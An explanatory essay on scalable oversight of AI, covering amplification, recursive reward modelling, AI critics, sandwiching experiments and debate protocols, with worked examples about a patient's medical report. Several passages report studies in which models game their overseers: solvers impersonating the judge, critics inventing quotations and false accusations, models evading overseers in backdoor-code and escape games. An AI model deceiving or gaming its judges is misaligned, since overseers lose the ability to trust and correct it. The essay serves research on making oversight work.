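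But norms can settle how an assistant should behave even when nobody knows which preferences are right. Friends, doctors and teachers help people whose wishes change, usually without a theory of which self should prevail, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about AI for this reason. When Alice orders the burger, a good assistant could remind her of what she asked for, answer her questions honestly and ask whether she wants to withdraw the instruction. It could also have asked her at the start how to handle this situation, for example by waiting a day before letting her cancel. Alice might accept that procedure both when she gives the instruction and when she orders the burger, even though what she wants for lunch has changed.

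## What scalable oversight is and why it might work

The standards of a good assistant can shape its training only if someone can tell whether an answer meets them. Suppose Alice's assistant reads ten years of her medical records and writes a 60-page report concluding that she can safely give up her diet. In RLHF, a labeller would compare this report with another of similar length and pick the better one. Most labellers couldn't tell which was better. A cardiologist could, but would need hours for each pair. Researchers call work on both problems scalable oversight.

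### Too little time or too little knowledge

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes scalable oversight as the problem of training an AI when the designer can evaluate the true objective, but doing so takes too much time or effort to repeat often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. The true objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, and nobody can do that for every training example. Developers therefore use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess. The paper suggests giving the robot its true reward on only a small share of its attempts, perhaps 10%, and having it learn which of the easier signals predict that reward.

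Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, similarly sent only suspicious answers to an expensive, trusted labeller and the rest to a cheap one. They identified suspicious answers with a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is deceptive. When they set the classifier to flag 99% of deceptive answers in the training data, undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with one billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion.

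The savings depended on training the detector on similar data. At a setting that caught 90% of deceptive answers, a well-matched detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers. Detectors trained on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14% of those answers, and 43% and 67% of a Qwen model's honest answers. At the higher rates, the expensive labellers would have to read much of the data.

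*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the problem by ability, as how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. More inspections would solve the office worker's problem because she can recognise a clean office, but a labeller could study Alice's medical report for a month and still not know whether its account of her medicines was right.

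*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, uses "scalable oversight" for both problems. They overlap, but evidence about one may not apply much to the other. A tool that lets cardiologists read reports twice as fast saves experts time, but it may not help a labeller who doesn't understand the report.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for using AI to help human judges rests on four premises:

1. What a person would conclude with enough knowledge and time to think is the right standard for training.
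2. On hard tasks, people's unaided judgement falls short of that standard.
3. Checking work with help is easier than doing it.
4. The help improves people's judgement without corrupting it.

If all four are true, developers can train AI systems on tasks that no person could do or judge alone.

The standard in the first premise comes from Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They suggest that the right answer to a question is the one a person would give if they were shown their biases, had access to all the world's knowledge, and could think as long as they liked. Philosophers call the result of such a process reflective equilibrium. It resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, but Irving and Askell want to approximate it by giving real people arguments to consider.

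They also raise the main objection, that the idea may not be well defined for actual people. Human moral judgement is a messy mixture of reasoning and other processes, and removing the errors may not leave an ideally rational person. They expect individuals and cultures to disagree even after reflection. This matters little when a judge checks whether Alice's report gives the right cholesterol level, but a lot when the judge decides whether enjoying her food is worth a slightly higher risk of heart disease.

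Studies of software reviewers support the claim that unaided judgement falls short. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave AI-written code to contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, yet they caught far fewer deliberately planted bugs than AI critics did. This may show only that OpenAI needed different reviewers. Some of the contractors didn't know the relevant code libraries, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models. Hiring such experts is an alternative to AI help, although there may not be enough of them.

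Whether checking is easier than doing depends on the task. Suppose someone wants a round trip through 50 cities that visits each one exactly once, using only direct trains. Finding a route may take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed route by going down the list. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues use this kind of problem to argue that evaluation is often easier than production. They accept that the advantage disappears when the answer is only yes or no, because the judge must then solve the problem to check it. They suggest asking for an explanation as well. If a route exists, the route itself is enough, but there may be no short explanation of why no route exists. A medical report's claim that no other condition could explain a patient's symptoms is hard to check for the same reason.

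Irving and Askell expect help to amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to change their mind could become less biased, while one who welcomes anything that confirms their views could become more so. Help might therefore work well for judges above some level of ability and do harm below it. This is an intuition, and it needs testing with real judges.

### Iterated amplification

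Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to build up a training signal for tasks too large for one person. In iterated amplification, a person working with several copies of an AI teaches the next version of that AI:

1. The person takes a hard question and breaks it into smaller ones. Copies of the AI answer these, and the person combines their answers.
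2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing the smaller questions and combining the answers.
3. That model and the copies of the AI answer many more questions in the same way.
4. The AI trains on the results until it can give similar answers directly, without splitting the question.
5. The improved AI takes over as the helper, and the process continues.

At first the AI's answers are useless, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and it learns those too. If each question splits into four and the process works through five levels, the final answer reflects work equivalent to about a thousand people each answering one of the smallest questions. The team of the person and copies of the AI can be inefficient, as long as it does somewhat better than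 one copy alone, so that the AI has something to learn.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the AI had to work out where an item would end up after the same shuffle of 64 items was repeated many times. To follow an item through 32 shuffles, the AI can split the question in two, asking where the item is after 16 shuffles and then where another 16 would move an item from that position. The method learned all five kinds almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

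However, a fixed program split the questions in these experiments, and no people took part. The researchers say that the results do not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks. They discuss the task of comparing two designs for a city's transport system, which requires someone to weigh cost against convenience and decide which risks are acceptable. The AI would learn these value judgements, as they stood during training, from the person who combined the answers.

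### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. In this approach, assistants help people judge work instead of producing it. Developers first train an assistant, $A_1$, using ordinary feedback on tasks that people can judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps people judge the work of a second system, $A_2$, which is trained on more ambitious tasks. The process repeats, with people training each $A_k$ with help from $A_{k-1}$.

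Suppose we want to train an AI to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so AI helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People can judge a plot summary much more easily than a novel, so they can train these helpers first.

An amplified AI learns to copy the answers of a team made up of a person and their helpers, while an AI trained by recursive reward modelling learns to earn the team's approval. The second AI can therefore write a better novel than the team could, but it can also learn to exploit whatever the team overlooks, as can an AI trained on any other reward model.

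Leike and colleagues compare the chain of assistants to a mathematical proof by induction. If the first assistant is trustworthy, and each trustworthy assistant leads to another trustworthy one, all are trustworthy. They leave open whether small errors grow from one assistant to the next. They also point out that the checks must cover every aspect of the work, because the new system may change anything the checks leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same problem with proxies that omit something people value. A second assistant could look for missing checks, but it might also miss some.

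### How an error passes upward

Alice's medical report suits either method. The judge isn't a doctor but has helpers that can search her records and the medical literature.

| What the judge needs to know | What the helpers check |
|---|---|
| Are Alice's results right? | Do the figures match the laboratory record? Are the dates correct? |
| Do the results mean her risk is low? | Does the cited guideline say so? Does it apply to someone of her age who takes her medicines? |
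| Would her risk stay low without the diet? | What did the cited trials find? Were the participants similar to Alice? |
| Is anything missing? | Do her records mention a condition or test that the report ignores? |

Now suppose the clinic has filed another patient's blood test under Alice's name. One helper compares the report with the laboratory record and correctly says that the figures match. Another correctly says that, under the guideline, these figures mean low risk. The judge combines these answers and approves the report, though Alice's own cholesterol is still high. The reasoning based on the misfiled test is sound, so checking it again wouldn't reveal the mistake. To catch it, someone had to ask whether the new results were plausible given her earlier ones.

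The approval then becomes training data that rewards the assistant for a report in which it never questioned the blood test, so it is no more likely to question one in its next report. In recursive reward modelling, this assistant may later help evaluate other reports, and it will not tell the evaluators to look for such mix-ups.

Ordinary mistakes also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 60 checks and helpers get each one right 98% of the time, all 60 will be right in only about 30% of reports. Using three helpers for each check and taking a majority vote would raise this to 93% if their mistakes were independent. If the helpers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, voting leaves the figure at 30%. Many mistakes would be harmless, because not every check affects the conclusion. In the shuffling puzzles, Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly with each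 extra level of questions.

### When experts disagree about the parts

Both methods assume that the questions eventually become easy enough for a person to answer correctly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, casts doubt on this for many research tasks. It examines plans to have AI agents do the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. Part of such a task might be deciding how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about a more advanced one. That question is narrower than whether the advanced model is safe, but experts may still disagree about it.

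Alice's report has the same difficulty. Suppose its best evidence comes from a trial in men over 60. A helper can confirm who took part, but somebody must still decide how well the results apply to Alice, and two good cardiologists might disagree. If the developers record one cardiologist's view as correct, the assistant will learn it as fact.

Even when all the answers are correct, the judge can also combine them wrongly. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that Alice can safely stop her diet, and the report cites three studies that would each triple those odds on their own. If the studies are independent, the odds become 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. If all three analysed the same patients in the same way, they may amount to one study, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to handle such overlaps.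 The problem may be worse when AI agents produce the evidence, because agents built from the same model share its blind spots.

They think splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. The question about the trial, for example, is surely easier to judge than a 60-page report. How often this holds for the research tasks that worry them is, in their view, an open question.

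### Critiques written by models

A simpler form of help is to have a model point out faults in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary said a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the setting was a video game. Labellers who saw such critiques found about 50% more faults than those who worked alone. Critiques also helped labellers find the intended fault 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

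Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to find flaws in. But a model can sometimes detect that an answer is flawed without naming the flaw. The study found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them. Unless the model names the flaw, a judge has little to check against the text.

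Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF. Planting bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. When they ranked critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with one another less often, and critics trained on those rankings did worse.

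Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than planted. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless". Most of them were in tasks other than coding, and the critic had no special training for those tasks. By a rough estimate, a larger model would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training to match what this training achieved on planted bugs.

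CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques contained more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Contractors who edited its critiques often deleted some of its comments. Working together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms. This result supports involving humans, but the contractors could often check whether a bug was real by running the code, whereas the judge of Alice's report can't take her off her diet to test a criticism.

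### The sandwiching test

Researchers need to know whether an oversight method works before they rely on it for questions that nobody can answer. Bowman and colleagues developed a test from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then mark the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or opening a medical book.

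The first experiment, run at Anthropic, used a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with or without a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
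|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Group vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, to ask about each option separately, and to ask for quotations they could find in the story.

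The results cover only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each of the two groups of five because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, an advantage nobody would have on a question with no known answer. The experiment tested whether people could get good answers from a model, but did not use those answers to train one.

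On the exam questions, the model's help raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underrating themselves to overrating themselves. When the group was 99% sure of an answer, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. Such overconfidence is a problem in training because a confident wrong label does more harm than an uncertain one, which developers can set aside.

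Models have since become much better at exam questions, so the test now needs harder tasks to be useful. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that specialists find easy to judge and other people find hard, and research problems solved too recently for a model to have learned the answer. The method still depends on having experts who know more than the model. Bowman and colleagues hope that success in such tests will eventually justify relying on a technique without those experts, but the tests can't directly show that it works once no expert knows more than the model.

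### When help makes judges worse

Later studies give mixed evidence on whether AI help corrupts human judgement. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a clear success with people who review requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who has not responded to a claim. Across 204 comparisons, an assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut reviewing time by more than 25%. Reviewers' confidence didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, so the overconfidence in the 2022 experiment is not inevitable. The reviewers were using citations to check separate requirements, and splitting a task should help most with this kind of work.

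The results for fact-checking were less consistent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rated the claims it was confident about and people rated the rest, which was more accurate than using the AI's ratings alone. In one set of experiments, giving the people AI assistance improved accuracy further. In another, it barely changed the best accuracy, which was 90.4% without assistance and 90.7% with it. Showing people everything the assistant produced, including its rating and its confidence, made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that assistance that works for one group of raters may fail with another, or even with the same people later.

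One likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A judge who reads the AI's verdict first may look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines this in two studies and emphasises how hard it is to help people who have seen the output of an AI that is usually right. A judge who always agrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will miss every error that oversight is meant to catch.

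AI help can also make several judges' opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four raters are very weak evidence, and the raters may have agreed because the critique was good. But if a shared critique produces agreement by directing everyone to the same issues, the four ratings provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The AI also reviewed its own critique, rated it 8 and found no faults.

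Training a model on the approval of assisted judges adds a further risk, because it rewards the model for whatever they approve, including mistakes that they and their helpers miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors are then concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Most of these studies measured how well judges do on a fixed set of answers, which doesn't show how well they would do after a model had trained against them.

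### Success as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the system under supervision becomes more capable than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, as in chess. If $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ is that of the system trying to evade it, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

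An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers gave each language model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games. They then related these ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating, to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

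| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious feature in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

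These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, as in recursive reward modelling, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Each step is easier than a single large one, but all the steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, for both sides. If equally able players are evenly matched, a direct check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed less than 6% of the time. If the overseer has a built-in advantage of 400 points, the direct check succeeds 50% of the time. Each of the two smaller steps then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. By this calculation, a chain helps only when the game gives the overseer a built-in advantage over the model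 being checked.

The percentages come from lines fitted to simplified games, so they don't predict how often real oversight will fail. The models attempted to deceive because their prompts told them to, and all the overseers were models too. In Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work, and their working programs were no better at escaping notice. The results give developers a reason to check how quickly a particular method weakens, instead of assuming an overseer that handles today's system will handle the next one.

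### What laboratories use

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reported "no documented case" of leading AI laboratories using such protocols in production. CriticGPT came close, because OpenAI tested it on data from the process that trained ChatGPT, with reviewers from the same pool of contractors. But McAleese and colleagues presented it as a demonstration, which doesn't establish that critics became a routine part of labelling. Companies also don't publish everything about how they train their models, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses these methods.

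Bowkis and colleagues attribute current models' skill at tasks such as writing to training on human feedback or on models' critiques of their own work. Neither method requires a person to work through a hard judgement with AI help. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that preference learning is becoming a smaller part of training as developers use more tasks whose answers a program can check.

The shortage of human attention that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 has become pressing at AI labs. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can approve work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues expect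 the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They propose that independent auditors regularly ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI assistance, and that development of that work stop if those people can't.

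## Debate as a way to inform human judgement

In the example of Alice's medical report, every helper answered correctly, but the judge approved a report based on another patient's blood test because nobody asked whose test it was. Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Each system wins by exposing flaws in the other's case, so one of them has a reason to ask whether the test was Alice's.

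### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems improve by playing against copies of themselves, as the best Go programs do. After training, the system can give users its opening answer without a debate.

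The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training debaters to win should teach them to be honest, because a false answer gives the opponent something to attack. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where the claim holds.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no reply, Bali wins. Each debater attacks the other's latest point instead of listing everything that could matter, such as the beaches or the price of flights. If the first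 debater drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii, they lose, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska.

A debate about Alice's report could be equally short. The opponent might quote her earlier cholesterol results and argue that such a steep fall in a few weeks is implausible. The judge would only need to check two lab sheets. But this works only if the opponent notices the fall, and two copies of the same model may overlook the same things.

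### Settling a large question with one check

Irving and colleagues show how far this can go with the example of counting primes. Suppose the debaters are asked how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The answer is 18, but a dishonest debater says 19. The rules require it to say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 11 in the lower half and 7 in the upper half, so it has to lie about at least one of them to reach 19, and it says 11 and 8. The opponent challenges the upper half, the dishonest debater has to split that range too, and so on.

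| Range in dispute | Dishonest debater's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49 to 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 57 to 64 | 3 | 2 |
| 57 to 60 | 2 | 1 |
| 57 to 58 | 1 | 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits, the dishonest debater has to claim that 57 is prime. The judge can see that 57 is 3 × 19, and before that only had to check that each pair of counts added up. Because every split halves the range, a dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take only about 40 splits. A debater who answered 18 could give a true count for every range, so no challenge would succeed.

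### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues generalise this example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its effort grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A debate about question $q$ then settles whether

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

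In words, the first debater can make an opening statement $x_0$ and then respond to whatever the opponent says at each turn, so that the judge finally says yes. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in Go when the game has a limit on turns. A judge who hears only one side can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a train route through 50 cities.

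The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. In their own, much simpler experiment, a program that recognised handwritten digits from six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit at the start, much as the dishonest debater had to commit to its counts of primes. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%.

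The theorem also assumes the judge is known, whereas debaters in training have to learn from verdicts what the judge will accept. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this learning problem and find that learning can be very sensitive to the judge's errors. They construct problems on which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least some fixed multiple of $d \times k$ mistakes if $k$ verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labels, $k$ wrong labels eventually add only about $k$ mistakes. These are worst cases, so they don't predict results on typical questions, but they show that a system trained by a judge who is right 99% of the time won't necessarily be that accurate.

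### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater knew the true count for every range. If it had known only that the total of 19 was wrong, it would have had to guess at each split which half contained the error, and it would have lost if it challenged a half whose count was correct. The probability of guessing correctly six times in a row is 1 in 64. With 40 splits, it is about one in a trillion.

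Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, credit Barnes with pointing out the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that its opponent cannot refute with a reasonable amount of work. The judge sees only that the argument was not refuted, which would also be true of a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the steps:

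1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats with that claim.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted judge checks it.

The estimator doesn't have to find the error. If it predicts that one of 20 claims is false but can't identify which, it can give each a probability of 95%. If the prover can't identify the false claim either, it can't pick a claim whose probability is badly wrong, so it gains nothing by hiding the error.

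As a result, the estimator can reject an honest prover's sound argument. Suppose all 20 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one. If the estimator gives each claim a 95% probability and treats them as independent, it gives the conclusion only 36%, despite being only slightly wrong about each claim. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of their claims. A proof with 20 essential steps isn't stable, but a conclusion supported by most of 20 studies may be.

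Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, propose a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. In their example, an AI says that a modelling assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose the AI lists 66 such papers. If fewer than half of the 99 actually qualify, at least 17 of the 66 are listed falsely, and a challenger who checks one at random has about a 26% chance of finding a false listing. Ten random checks would find at least one false listing about 95% of the time.

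If the AI claims only 50 papers, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion, and a random check would find it 2% of the time. Under the new protocol, the AI loses if the challenger points out that the argument is this fragile. Honesty is then each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Prover–estimator debate has a weaker guarantee. The estimator has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy, and the guarantee holds only on average across questions.

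The disadvantage is that an honest AI also loses if exactly 50 papers support its conclusion. Li and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many fuzzy human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. They also prove that no protocol can check such arguments with much less effort if it can only ask people for verdicts. But rejecting such arguments rules out a lot of ordinary reasoning. For example, the conclusion that Alice can safely stop her diet may depend on the blood test being hers, the guideline applying to her and her medicines being compatible with her new meals.

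A guarantee about the best strategy also doesn't show that training will find it. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. But the estimator sometimes failed even to produce a valid probability, so models this small may not be capable enough for the task.

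### Training against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test of whether debate keeps a weak judge useful while a stronger model trains on its verdicts. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge instead of human ratings. The model in training, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved mathematics problems similar to those in a demanding American school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

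In the comparison condition, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate condition, the model that wrote the solution also wrote a critique, which the judge read before deciding. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

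Without a critic, the solver learned judge hacking: winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge also became more superficial, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of this fairly small gap. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one. Developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays accurate if they run it past that point.

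The judge's verdicts also remained informative with a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured this by the correlation between verdicts and correct answers, because a judge can have high accuracy without being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 72 of those and 24 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is 73% accurate, but it approves 96% of the right solutions and 96% of the wrong ones, so its approval doesn't help distinguish them and the correlation is zero.

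Some of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so judge hacking had less chance to develop in the same number of steps. The judge and solver also came from the same model family, so they may be more alike than a person and a highly capable AI.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate leaves the incentive to fool the judge in place, because the critic has it too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, since the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

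Asking the critic to be honest made little difference. Most critics were told to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. They often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end, because they received more reward for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Critics then invented quotations and made false accusations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought the judge's accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique. However, the solver's replies were poorly argued and included text in all capitals and personal accusations.

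Kenton and colleagues discuss another team's 2026 experiment, in which debate training also made solutions more accurate, but the critics exploited the judge with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, which may explain some of the difference.

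Solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse, because the solver benefits from being right as long as correct solutions win more often than incorrect ones. This is still true if, for example, a critic lowers the success rate of correct solutions from 80% to 30% and that of incorrect ones from 40% to 10%. But if the critic always wins, every solution gets zero reward and the solver learns nothing.

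A better judge also helps. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic problems without debate. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, including one in which the solver added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The other judges accepted 76% to 99%. Judges that were originally better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less. Twelve combinations of judge and solver were too few to separate this from the effect of the capability gap, which Engels and colleagues had found to weaken oversight.

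### When a second voice helps

Experiments on debate often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before a judge and nobody argues against it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training consultants brought no such gain.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. They used programming and logic problems and five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The consultant defended an answer it had produced, so unlike in some earlier studies, it never had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

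Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have approved. The other two pairs showed no benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that these two problems explain the lack of benefit. A critic who knows no more cardiology than the judge has little to add about Alice's report, and even a good objection doesn't help if the judge never checks it against her laboratory records.

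A single critique gave almost all the benefit in these tests, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. But the extra round did help the weakened judge in the Google DeepMind experiment, possibly because the critics there had trained against the judge and learned to bluff, so the solver had more to rebut.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. On the topic of supersonic aircraft, for example, participants decided whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. They chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The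 researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about their topic.

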